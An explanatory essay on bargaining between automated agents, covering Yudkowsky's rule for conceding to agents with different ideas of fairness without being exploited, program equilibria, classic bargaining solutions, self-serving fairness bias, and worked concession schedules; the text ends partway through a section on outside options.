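# Fairness concessions and exploitation in bargaining between automated agents

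## The bargaining problem and what counts as being exploited

In game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two parties can both gain from an agreement but want different agreements. A buyer and a seller face one whenever several prices would leave both better off than no sale. Talks can break down even when both parties want a fair deal, because they may disagree about what is fair, and each may fear that the other is only pretending to hold its view to get more. The problem is harder for software agents that negotiate for people or firms, because someone has to write down beforehand what the agent will accept, and the other side may be able to read it.

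In a 2013 blog post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule for bargaining agents. He argued that an agent can accept less than its fair share as long as the other side also gets less than the agent considers fair for it. He said the idea came from the latest MIRI workshop and asked readers whether anyone had published it before. This was most likely the workshop on decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, that MIRI's *Research Workshops* page dates to September 7–13, 2013.

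### Payoffs, frontier and fallback

John Nash gave the bargaining problem its standard form in 1950. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) restates it as a set of points in the plane plus one special point. Each point in the set is a pair of payoffs, one for each player, that some feasible agreement would bring. The special point gives the payoffs of the status quo. Payoffs are utilities, numbers scaled so that an agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. The set is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two feasible points is also feasible, because a lottery between the two agreements can give that point as its expected payoff.

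The Pareto frontier is the set of deals where neither side can gain unless the other loses. If a deal falls short of the frontier, some other deal would be better for one side and no worse for the other. The fallback, or disagreement point, is the outcome if the two sides don't reach a deal.

Yudkowsky's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 2; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 2 points (5 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0) and lowers the other player's score by 3. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Yudkowsky has the two agents, here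 called A and B, play the game four times and adds up their points.

| Play over four rounds | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate throughout | 12 | 12 |
| A cooperates throughout, B defects once | 9 | 14 |
| A cooperates throughout, B defects twice | 6 | 16 |
| Each defects alone in two rounds | 10 | 10 |
| Both defect throughout | 8 | 8 |

The first three rows lie on the frontier. Starting from (12, 12), A loses 3 points and B gains only 2 in every round where B alone defects, so when A's total is x ≤ 12, B can get at most 20 − ⅔x. Lotteries fill the gaps between whole numbers of defections. The other half of the frontier, where A defects, is the mirror image. The fallback is (8, 8), which in this game is also the Nash equilibrium.

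### Agreements that bind through readable code

The rules of the game don't enforce a promise to cooperate. The fourth round is the last, so neither player can respond to a defection there, and both defect. Since the outcome of the fourth round is then fixed, the same reasoning applies to the third, and then to each earlier round. The agents therefore need some outside means of enforcing their deal. Yudkowsky assumes that they have common knowledge of each other's source code, meaning that each can read the other's program, each knows that the other can, and so on.

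Economists and computer scientists had studied this assumption since the 1980s. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Moshe Tennenholtz named the associated equilibrium concept "program equilibrium" in 2004. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, describes it as a Nash equilibrium of the "meta-game" of choosing which program to play. The simplest example uses a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither owner gains by submitting a different program, because the remaining copy would defect against it. But as Critch points out, even an irrelevant change to one program's text, such as an added comment, makes the two programs defect against each other.

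A sturdier method, and the one Yudkowsky mentions, is modal cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes a program named FairBot that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each copy's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if statement P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. Here P is "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The system can prove that P is true if it is provable, because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of P. So P is provable, and both copies find a proof and cooperate. Two versions of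 FairBot written in different programming languages can do the same.

It is rarely possible to prove how a large neural network will behave, which is one reason *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that run each other instead. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls full transparency, in which agents can read each other's code, a strong assumption. It notes that in most practical settings agents see only part of one another. For example, an outsider may be able to query a deployed model without seeing its weights. Yudkowsky's bargaining argument requires somewhat less than full transparency. Each side must be able to predict what the other will accept, and there must be some way to make a deal hold.

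Programs that can read each other's code can enforce an agreement, but this does not settle how they divide the gains. Cooper and colleagues restate a theorem of Tennenholtz that, with some restrictions on the programs, a program equilibrium can produce exactly those feasible payoffs that give each player at least its minimax value, the lowest payoff to which the other side can hold it. In the four-round game that value is 8, since a player can guarantee 8 by always defecting and cannot get more against an opponent who always defects. So (12, 12) can be an equilibrium, and so can (9, 14). To sustain (9, 14), A submits a program that cooperates throughout with B's exact program and always defects against any other, while B submits one that defects once against A's exact program and always defects against any other. If A changes its program, it gets at most 8 instead of 9, and if B changes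 its program, it gets at most 8 instead of 14. The theorem gives no reason to expect one of these equilibria over another.

### Why (9, 14) is a bad deal to accept

Suppose that A reads B's program and finds that B will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if A cooperates in all four. A would get 9 by accepting these terms. If A refuses, B will defect in every round and A will get 8. Accepting is therefore better by one point if B's program is fixed and the decision is considered on its own.

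Yudkowsky considers it obvious that a rational agent should refuse, because B's program need not be fixed. B, or whoever writes B, can read A's program before choosing an offer. If A's code accepts (9, 14), B can get 14 by offering that deal and only 12 by offering full cooperation, so it has no reason to offer full cooperation. If A's code rejects any deal that gives A less than 12, B must choose between 12 and the fallback of 8, so it does best to cooperate. A gets no offer better than 9 because it is willing to settle for 9. An agent that accepts anything better than 8 could end up with even less, since the other side can use a lottery to leave it 8.1 and take 14.6, which is still a point on the frontier.

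Refusing leaves A worse off against an opponent whose program really is fixed on (9, 14), perhaps because its designer never looked at A. A then gets 8 instead of 9. Yudkowsky defends refusal as a policy, and his argument holds when enough of the agents that A may meet adjust their offers to what A's code accepts.

### A definition of exploitation

An agreement at (9, 14) leaves both agents above the fallback, A by 1 point and B by 6, but A is still a victim in some sense. Defining that sense requires a standard other than the fallback. Yudkowsky supposes that each agent has a fair point, an outcome on the Pareto frontier that it considers fair. He calls the method for picking this point "magical" to make clear that he is not trying to supply it. Several methods exist, and they pick different points. A's fair point is (12, 12). An agent is exploited if it gets less than its own payoff at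 its fair point while the other agent gets more than the other's payoff at that same point.

The workshop participants wrote a fuller condition on a whiteboard, as an attempted definition of an unexploitable agent. It has two parts:

- The agent does worse than its fair payoff only if the other side also does worse than the agent's fair point would give it.
- If bargaining fails, the agent does worse than the fallback only if the other side also does worse than the fallback.

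With (12, 12) as the fair point, A may not accept (9, 14), because A would get less than 12 and B would get more. A may accept (10, 10), where both get less. In this game, the second part amounts to never accepting less than 8. The two agents together always earn at least 16 points over four rounds, so if one gets less than 8, the other must get more than 8. The second part matters more in games where the parties can damage each other, as in a strike or a war. Yudkowsky adds that the definition rules out giving in to blackmail, since an agent that gives in ends up worse off than it should be while the blackmailer ends up better off.

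The whiteboard wording is slightly stricter than the idea of exploitation behind it. Suppose that A gets 10 and B gets exactly 12. B neither gains nor loses from A's loss, but the whiteboard condition still forbids A to accept. One reader of the post argued that an agent that accepts is exploitable because it does worse and its opponent does not. The reply was that the opponent gains nothing by bringing the outcome about. The stricter condition gives the other side a reason not to press for more, while the looser idea only requires that it have no reason to do so.

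Barasz and colleagues use "unexploitable" more narrowly, for an agent that never cooperates while its opponent defects. This works for a single round, where an agent only has to avoid the payoff of 0, but over several rounds it differs from Yudkowsky's notion. Two agents that take turns defecting would each break the narrower rule twice and finish at (10, 10), where neither has profited from the other. Yudkowsky's definition depends only on final payoffs. It compares each agent's payoff with a benchmark for that agent, never with the other agent's payoff, so changing the scale of either agent's utility doesn't affect it. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) later generalised Yudkowsky's definition by giving each player a set of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

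### When both sides refuse

An agent can satisfy the definition by refusing every outcome that gives it less than its fair payoff. It loses nothing by this policy against an agent with the same fair point, and it gets a payoff of 12 against an opportunist who reads its code. The policy fails when the two agents sincerely disagree about what is fair.

Suppose that B considers (11, 13) fair, perhaps because it bears a burden that the point totals leave out. B then sees A's proposal of (12, 12) as attempted exploitation under the same definition that A uses, because it would give B less than 13 and A more than 11. B refuses it for the same reason that A objects to (9, 14). If each agent insists on its own fair payoff, no outcome satisfies both, and they end up with (8, 8). The two proposals differ by only one point for each agent, but failing to agree leaves both agents 4 points worse off than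 under A's proposal, and leaves A 3 points and B 5 points worse off than under B's.

The post's figure of (11, 13) lies just outside what the stated payoffs allow. When A gets 11, the formula for the frontier gives B at most 20 − 22⁄3, or 12⅔, which the agents reach if A cooperates throughout and B defects in one round with probability one third. The argument still holds with B's fair point corrected to (11, 12⅔). A insists on at least 12 and B on at least 12⅔, no outcome on the frontier gives both, and the result is still (8, 8). The argument requires only that the agents hold two different points on the frontier to be fair, each favoring the agent that holds it.

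A could avoid the loss by accepting B's fair point. But then any agent that meets A would do better with a fair point of (11, 13) than with one of (12, 12), so agents or their designers would have a reason to adopt it. Reading B's code helps little. It can confirm that B treats (11, 13) as fair, but that would also be true if a designer had built B that way to get the higher payoff.

But refusing everything below one's fair payoff is stricter than the definition requires. At (10, 11), for instance, both agents get less than either of them thinks fair, so neither counts as exploited, and both are better off than at (8, 8). Whether an agent can accept less than its fair payoff in such cases depends on how the other side will respond once it knows the agent is willing to do so. Can an agent concede something to those who honestly disagree with it about fairness, without rewarding those who shift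 their idea of fairness to get the concession?

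## Where ideas of a fair outcome come from and why they differ

Two agents can disagree in good faith about fairness because the payoffs in a bargaining problem don't by themselves determine a fair split. A utility scale only represents which gambles an agent prefers, so multiplying all of B's payoffs by ten changes none of B's choices, and the new payoffs describe B equally well. In the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, (12, 12) seems the obvious choice because the payoffs are symmetric, but that symmetry depends on the scale used for each agent. With B's payoffs rescaled, the same outcome is (12, 120).

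Yudkowsky concedes in a clarification to *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* that utilities have no natural unit or zero, which is why he left his "magical" solution unspecified. He hoped that finding a good way to use the solution might later show what it should be. Until then, each agent has to use its own solution, and economists have proposed several.

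### Three ways to divide 100

Suppose that A and B have $100 to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. A's utility equals the number of dollars it receives. B's utility is the square root of that number, so $100 gives B a utility of 10 and $25 gives it a utility of 5. B is therefore risk-averse, because a coin toss between $100 and nothing is worth the same to it as $25 for certain.

If A's utility is its share x of 100 and B's is the square root of the remainder, equal payoffs require x = √(100 − x), which gives A 9.5 and B 90.5. Multiplying B's utilities by ten raises A's share to 61.8, and multiplying them by a hundred raises it to 99.0. Equal payoffs can therefore justify almost any division until someone fixes the utility scales.

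The Nash solution avoids this by selecting the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains over the fallback. *Sharing a Risky Cake* (Baqaee, 2011) applies this formula to two people dividing a cake. Changing the unit of B's utility multiplies every product by the same number, so the solution still selects the same deal. In the illustration, the product is x√(100 − x), which is largest when x is 66.7.

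Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived this rule from a few general assumptions, which textbooks usually list as four:

- The solution lies on the Pareto frontier.
- It does not depend on the unit or zero of either player's utility (scale invariance).
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both players get the same payoff (symmetry).
- Removing deals that the solution did not select leaves the solution unchanged (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

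Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last assumption in 1975. Their solution gives each player the same fraction of its maximum, which is the most it could get from any deal that leaves the other side no worse off than the fallback. Here A's maximum is 100 and B's is 10, so x/100 must equal √(100 − x)/10. This holds when x is 61.8, which gives each player 61.8 percent of its maximum. Equal division ignores utilities and gives each side 50.

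| Solution | A's money | B's money | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 5.8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 38.2 | 61.8 | 6.2 |
| Equal division | 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 |

The choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions depends on whether deals that nobody would choose should affect the outcome. Suppose a new regulation prevents B from receiving more than 60. The Nash solution still gives A 66.7, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 70.3 instead of 61.8, because B's maximum has fallen and A's has not. A supporter of the Nash solution can reply that nobody was going to pick the deals that the regulation ruled out. A supporter of Kalai–Smorodinsky can answer that B's claim should shrink because its prospects have become worse. I see no error in either argument.

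Both solutions give A more than half because B dislikes risk. Lahiri (1988), in *Risk Sensitivity in Bargaining and A Monotone Solution to Nashs bargaining Problem*, cites earlier results showing that, under both solutions, a player who becomes more risk-averse loses and the opponent gains. This can reverse when the deals themselves are gambles that might leave a player worse off than no deal, since a cautious player then needs better terms to sign. Someone who favors equal division may find it perverse that B gets less money for being more afraid of ending up with none.

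Even people who agree on a solution may hold it for different reasons. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, treat the Nash solution as a prediction. In their models, two players take turns making offers, and either impatience or the risk that talks break down pushes them to settle. As that pressure becomes negligible, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution. Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, instead derives the solution from scale invariance and a principle of distributive justice. The principle rejects an outcome if another would be better for both people, either as it stands or with their positions swapped. An agent that accepts the Nash solution only as a prediction has no particular reason to call it fair.

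People also base claims on facts that the payoffs don't include, such as who did the work or what the parties received before. Gächter and Riedl call such an entitlement a "moral property right" and argue that it influences negotiators independently of legal rights. Researchers also continue to propose formal solutions, such as the ROSE value in 2022.

### Sincere disagreement, bias and strategy

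If A claims 66.7 under the Nash solution and B claims 50 under equal division, the claims exceed the money available by 16.7. B may sincerely believe in equal division and apply it even when B loses money as a result. B may have found equal division persuasive because it favors B, without noticing that this was the reason. Or B may privately accept the Nash solution and announce equal division to get the extra 16.7. A hears the same claim in all three cases. B's conduct in other disputes would help A identify a sincere believer, who keeps to the rule even when it loses money. But a biased agent and a strategic one may both switch to whatever rule suits them, so A cannot easily distinguish them from past disputes.

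There is good evidence that people's ideas of fairness are biased in their own favor. Messick and Sentis (1979) asked people what someone who had worked ten hours should earn if someone who had worked seven hours earned $25. Equal pay would be $25, and an equal hourly rate would give $35.71. People who imagined that they had worked the ten hours answered $35.24 on average, while those who imagined that they had worked the seven answered $30.29. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found a similar bias among negotiators who faced a costly strike if they failed to settle.

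The most detailed experiments use a mock lawsuit. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 98 business students negotiated in pairs, with one student suing the other for $100,000 over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence. They had 30 minutes to settle, and each paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed, the plaintiff would receive what a real judge had awarded on the same evidence. The students did not know that this was $30,560. Before negotiating, each student named a fair settlement and guessed the judge's award, with a reward for an accurate guess.

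About half the pairs of students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Of these 23 pairs, 96 percent settled, compared with 65 percent of the 26 pairs who made no list. Plaintiffs' guesses of the award exceeded defendants' by an average of $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it. The sample is small, and the settlement rates reflect only nine failures without the list and one with it. But the students had identical evidence and a reason to guess accurately, so neither private information nor strategy explains the gap in guesses well.

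Practicing lawyers' predictions also lean toward their own side, but lawyers partly choose which side to work for, as Spamann (2024) notes. The experiments avoid this problem by assigning roles at random. To test whether the bias causes failed negotiations, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, varied whether people learned their role before or after reading the evidence. Those who learned it first settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. A Bayesian analysis of their data shifted most of the weight to the hypothesis of no effect, though they still judged the replication successful. I trust the direction of the original result more than its size. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*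 (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that documents the same bias outside the laboratory.

Listing the weaknesses of one's case may reduce bias less in ideas of fairness than in predictions. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave a personal injury case to 468 law students at twelve American law schools. The prompt to list weaknesses reduced bias in the students' predictions of the judgment, but not in what they considered a fair settlement. An agent's fair point is also a judgment of fairness, and there is no judge whose ruling could correct it. Telling people about the bias does not help either. In earlier work described by Babcock and colleagues, people who learned of the bias expected it in their opponents but seemed to think themselves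 immune.

Bargaining can fail simply because players don't recognize their own bias. *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining* models an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Some players in the model understand their own bias and others do not, and bargaining breaks down because of proposers who do not.

All these experiments studied people, but a person who specifies a fair outcome for a bargaining agent can have the same bias, and reading the code would not reveal it. Even without this bias, learning agents can end up with incompatible standards if their developers train them on different measures of social welfare.

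### Lying about utilities instead of fairness

An agent can ask for more without disputing the solution, by misreporting its own utilities. Suppose that A and B both accept the Nash solution and that A must rely on B's account of B's utilities. If B reports truthfully, it gets 33.3. If B falsely claims to value money linearly, as A does, the problem looks symmetric and B gets 50.

Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian (1979) proved the general result for one divisible good. Each player reports a utility function with u(0) = 0 that shows no taste for risk, so each extra unit of money adds no more utility than the last. The Nash solution divides the money so that the ratio u′/u is the same for both players, where u′ is the rate at which utility rises with money. A report with a higher ratio at every amount therefore earns a larger share. At an amount y, a linear report has the ratio 1/y, the highest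 that any permitted report can have, while a square-root report has half that, 1/(2y). So each player does best to report linear utility whatever the other reports, and if both do, each gets 50.

The reports thus undo the effect of risk aversion, and the players arrive at equal division even if neither considers it fair. Joel Sobel (1981) studied bargaining over several goods, which the players may value differently. He found that the equilibria of the reporting game include the divisions that a competitive market would produce if both players started with equal incomes. Anthropelos and Boonen (2019) analyzed a practical case, reinsurance contracts in which firms submit their risk preferences and a weighted version of the Nash solution sets the terms.

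A false report of utilities can mislead A in a way that a skewed fairness claim does not. If B only claims that 50 is fair, A still knows what each deal is worth to B and can check whether B would gain by insisting, but that check uses the wrong numbers if B has misreported its utilities. For instance, if A believes that B values money linearly, it will treat a 50% chance of getting 50 as worth 25 to B, when B would trade it for a certain 12.5. Rescaling B's utilities would do no harm, but a false report like this one changes how B appears to rank gambles. Access to B's source code only partly solves the problem, because the code contains the utilities that the program pursues, and B's owner may have written in utilities other than its own.

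### A game of announcing solutions

van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, studied which fairness claims would survive if all agents chose them to serve themselves. In a two-player game, each player announces a bargaining solution and demands the payoff that this solution gives it. If the two demands are feasible together, the players get them. If not, the game removes every deal that would give either player more than it has just demanded, and each player applies its announced solution to the smaller set. This repeats until the demands are feasible together.

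*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* lets players announce only admissible solutions, which must lie on the Pareto frontier, be scale-invariant and symmetric, and be risk-sensitive, meaning that a player does no worse when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both qualify. Equalizing payoffs is not admissible because it is not scale-invariant, and dividing money equally is not admissible because a solution can use only the payoffs. These conditions still leave plenty of room for disagreement. In any given problem, the outcomes that admissible solutions select form an unbroken stretch of the frontier, so any point between two such outcomes can also be justified by an admissible solution.

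Van Damme proved that only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. To see why in the illustration, suppose that A announces the Nash solution and B announces Kalai–Smorodinsky. A demands 66.7 and B demands 38.2, which together exceed the amount available by 4.9. The game then removes all deals that give A more than 66.7 or B more than 38.2. A's demand stays at 66.7, because the Nash solution does not change when deals it did not select are removed. B's demand falls to 35.6, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on both sides' maximums, and B's has fallen proportionally more than A's (38 percent in utility, against 33 percent). In the next rounds B demands 34.4 and then 33.9, approaching 33.3, its share under the Nash solution.

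No other announcement would have earned B more. As long as B demands more than 33.3, the Nash deal remains available and A keeps demanding 66.7. If B demands less, it gets less. Announcing the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not give a player this protection. When both players announce it, A gets 61.8 and can raise its payoff to 66.7 by switching to the Nash solution.

The result gives a self-interested agent a reason to announce the Nash solution, but not a reason to think it fair. The result also depends on the rules of the game. B's excessive demand in the illustration did not hurt B, because the game kept shrinking the set until the demands were compatible. If incompatible demands had led straight to the fallback, B would have lost everything by making the same announcement.

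Later work on "meta-bargaining", the study of bargaining over which solution to use, changed these rules and got different answers. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* finds undesirable properties in van Damme's procedure and in an alternative by Chun, and fixes each without changing the solution it leads to. But another change to Chun's procedure makes the egalitarian solution, which gives both players equal gains, the only equilibrium in every game. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) let players revise their claims or press them in a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. Their procedure leads to the Nash solution when it allows no revisions and to Kalai–Smorodinsky when it allows all of them. The Nash solution also has support from outside such games, in Border and Segal's study of how an arbitrator should rank solutions (cited in Vartiainen 2007). But agents that want different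 solutions would have reason to want different procedures too, and none of these results shows what they should do if they cannot agree on one.

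## How the stepwise concession schedule works

To escape this stalemate, Yudkowsky proposes settling on an outcome such as (10, 11) in the four-round game, where A considers (12, 12) fair and B considers (11, 13) fair. Both agents do better than the fallback of (8, 8), and neither is exploited by its own standard of fairness.

B gains nothing by claiming that (11, 13) is fair. If B had shared A's view of fairness, the two would have agreed on (12, 12), and B would have 12 points instead of the 11 it gets from (10, 11). Both can accept this bargain without changing their minds about fairness. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* notes that B may be sad that A refused the outcome B considers truly fair, and A may still think that (10, 11) favors B.

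Many other outcomes between a fair point and the fallback have the same properties, so an agent needs a rule, set in advance, for which ones it will accept. The post recommends the same principle for negotiations in general, and adds that negotiators should make clear to the other side that both are doing worse than they would under a fair bargain.

### The procedure

A prepares its concession schedule in four steps:

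1. It fixes its fair point on the Pareto frontier.
2. It lists further outcomes, each worse for A and worse for B than the one before. The post's example is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with A's payoff first.
3. It ends the list well above the fallback if the outcomes become too lopsided.
4. It resorts to the fallback only if B accepts nothing on the list.

B does the same from its own fair point, and the two settle on the best outcome that both accept. Suppose B considers (99, 101) fair and also gives up 2 points for every point it takes from the other side. Its list is then (99, 101), (98, 99), (97, 97), and the agents meet at (98, 99). If B starts from (98, 102) instead, its list continues with (97, 100) and (96, 98), and they meet at (96, 98). B claims only 1 point more in the second case, but A ends up 2 points lower and B 1 point lower.

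A step may make A lose more than B, as all of these do, but it must make B lose something too. Otherwise, B could push A down the list without losing anything.

### From a list to a ceiling

Two short lists can have no outcome in common. If B starts from (98.5, 101.5) and takes the same steps, its next outcomes are (97.5, 99.5) and (96.5, 97.5), and neither is on A's list. A reader of the post suggested replacing the list with a function. For every payoff that A might receive, the function gives the highest payoff that A will let B have, which falls as A's payoff falls.

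In the four-round game, suppose A lowers its ceiling on B by half a point for each point A falls below 12. If A gets x, B may then get at most 12 − ½(12 − x), which is 11 when x is 10. If B uses the same rate and gets y, A may get at most 11 − ½(13 − y), which is 10 when y is 11. Both ceilings allow (10, 11), and no outcome within both gives either agent more. Correcting B's fair point to the feasible (11, 12⅔) moves the agreement to about (10.2, 11.1).

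*Cooperative Oracles* contains a rule of this form. Each of two players thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit its own payoff falls below 1.1, a player lowers the payoff it allows the other by 0.1. When both players apply this rule, each gets about 0.77, slightly less than the 0.8 it would have received by accepting the other's claim.

A falling ceiling also determines which of the mutually acceptable outcomes the agents should choose. If both agents would accept either of two outcomes, one better for A and the other better for B, they would also accept an outcome that gave each agent the higher of its two payoffs. This is because a higher payoff for A raises A's ceiling on B, and a higher payoff for B raises B's ceiling on A. So one of the acceptable outcomes is best for both. A comment under the post describes the exchange as both agents simultaneously stating the region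 of bargains they accept and getting the Pareto-optimal point of the overlap.

This assumes the two claims conflict. If A asked for 45 percent and B for 50, both would accept a range of points on the frontier, and they would only have to pick one.

### A linear model

A simple example shows what the agents lose when they disagree. A and B divide a pie of 100, each gets 0 at the fallback, and each one's payoff equals its share. A claims a and B claims b, so their claims exceed the pie by D = a + b − 100. Both agents use the same penalty rate s, so each lowers the other's permitted payoff by s for every unit its own payoff falls below its claim.

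Let u be the amount by which A ends below its claim, and v the amount by which B ends below its own. A's fair point leaves 100 − a for B, and A's penalty lowers this to 100 − a − su. B's claim is D more than 100 − a, so B falls short of it by at least D + su. The same reasoning applies to A. At the best outcome that both accept, the two conditions hold exactly:

v = D + su and u = D + sv

Subtracting one from the other gives v − u = s(u − v), which is possible only if u and v are equal. Each agent's shortfall is therefore u = D + su, or

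u = v = D/(1 − s)

The shortfall is larger than D because each agent's loss increases the other's. Each agent first loses D, the gap between what it claims and what the other allows. That loss lowers the other agent's ceiling by sD, the resulting losses of sD lower both ceilings by another s²D, and so on. The sum D + sD + s²D + … is D/(1 − s) when s is below 1.

The claims add up to 100 + D, and the agents together end 2D/(1 − s) below them. The part of the pie that nobody gets is therefore

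2D/(1 − s) − D = D(1 + s)/(1 − s)

If both agents claim 55, D is 10 and the results are as follows.

| Penalty rate s | Shortfall of each | Payoff of each | Value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 43.9 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 5 | 90 |

At a rate of 0, each agent gets exactly what the other considers fair for it. At a rate of 0.1, each gets only 1.1 less. Losses rise steeply above 0.5, and at 0.8 the agents destroy nine tenths of the pie because they disagree by ten units about how much each should get.

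The disagreement from the previous section between the Nash solution and equal division is larger. A claimed $66.7 and B claimed $50 out of $100, so D is 16.7. If they run their schedules in dollars at a rate of 0.1, A gets $48.1, B gets $31.5, and about $20 is wasted. At a rate of 0.5, A gets $33.3, B gets $16.7, and half the money is wasted. Two sincere agents would prefer a low rate. A higher rate makes sense only to deter agents who might shift their claims for their own gain.

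### When the schedules do not meet

With equal claims and a rate of 0.5, each agent gets 50 + D/2 − 2D, or 50 − 1.5D. This reaches 0 when D is 33.3, that is, when both claim 66.7. If they claim any more, their schedules have no outcome in common above the fallback, and both get nothing. At a rate of 0.1, the payoff doesn't reach 0 until both claim 90.9.

When claims are unequal, the schedule can fail at a smaller excess, because both agents lose the same amount and the one with the smaller claim runs out first. If A claims 80 and B claims 50, D is 30, but at a rate of 0.5 each agent would have to lose 60, which is more than B claimed.

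The agents may also use different rates. Let A's rate be p and B's rate be q. The conditions become v = D + pu and u = D + qv, so A's shortfall is D(1 + q)/(1 − pq) and B's is D(1 + p)/(1 − pq). Both grow without limit as pq approaches 1. If pq is 1 or more, as with rates of 0.5 and 2 or two rates of 1, the schedules never meet, however small the disagreement. This condition does not depend on the units of utility. Multiplying all of B's payoffs by ten makes A's rate ten times as large and B's a tenth as large, so the product stays the same.

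A schedule that keeps the proportions fixed seems reasonable but can fail every time. Suppose that A claims 55 and insists on the proportions 55 to 45 at every step, so that B never gets more than 45/55 of what A gets. If B insists on the same proportions in its own favor, only (0, 0) satisfies both. Insisting on proportions works for agents that agree. In another example from *Cooperative Oracles*, each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma refuses to let the other get more than it gets itself, and the best outcome that satisfies both is full cooperation. But a schedule is meant to handle disagreement, and when agents disagree, each has to let the proportions shift in the other's favor as it concedes.

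Two ceiling functions are guaranteed to cross if they have no jumps and if each agent's ceiling is still above the other's fallback payoff when the agent's own payoff has dropped to its fallback. The reader who proposed the ceiling function thought that they would always cross. In the linear model, the second condition means that a(1 + s) must be less than 100, so an agent that claims 55 can use any rate below 0.82. The ceiling need not be a straight line. An agent could penalize the first few units heavily and later ones lightly, which would keep a deal possible when the claims are far apart.

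This safeguard can leave A accepting almost nothing from a deal that still gives B much more. With a claim of 55 and a rate of 0.5, A's schedule runs from (55, 45) through (35, 35) and (15, 25) to (5, 20). The post therefore suggests that an agent should perhaps stop well short of the fallback if the skew becomes too extreme, but it does not specify a threshold.

Suppose A stops at (11.7, 23.3), the point beyond which B would get more than twice as much as A. If B claims 70 and also uses a rate of 0.5, the full schedules would give A 5 and B 20. With the stopping rule both get 0, so A gives up 5 units and B loses 20. This may be worthwhile for A if B's claim of 70 is a bluff and others like B are watching. If B is sincere, the rule destroys another 25 units for no benefit. "Twice as much" also depends on how A scales the two payoffs. A could avoid this by comparing what fraction of its fair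 gain each side still receives. A side's fair gain is what A's fair point gives it above the fallback. At the stopping point, A receives 21 percent of its fair gain and B 52 percent.

### Schedules that do not depend on the opponent

The post warns against choosing the descending sequence in a way that depends on the other agent and rewards that agent for skewed claims. The temptation can be strong. Suppose that A claims 55, B claims 65, and both use a rate of 0.5. Their schedules meet at 15 for A and 25 for B. A can read B's code, so it foresees this outcome and considers lowering its rate to 0 for this one opponent. A would then get 25 instead of 15, and B would get 45 instead of 25, so A seems to have no reason not to lower its rate.

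But B, or whoever wrote B, can read A's code too. If B had claimed 55, A would have kept its rate at 0.5 and each would have received 35. By claiming 65 instead, B causes A to soften and gets 45, leaving A with 25. B benefits from the larger claim because A is flexible. If A never softened, it would get only 15 against a B that really is committed to 65, but B would have a reason not to make that commitment.

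The warning still allows some kinds of adjustment. A may learn from B that the work costs B more than A had assumed, and this can change what A's own standard of fairness recommends. A commenter on the post pointed out that an agent could be willing to revise its idea of fairness without being exploitable, depending on what prompts the revision. The danger is in revising it because of how much the other side claims. A fact about costs is a safer reason if A can check it, since B could invent one.

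### Outside options

A penalty has to lower what the other side ends up with overall, and a worse result in one transaction may not do that. In the post's example, a seller who considers a paperclip buyer's price unfairly low might agree to it but sell only half as many paperclips as the buyer wants. If another seller makes the same offer, the buyer gets all the paperclips it wanted at less than the fair price.

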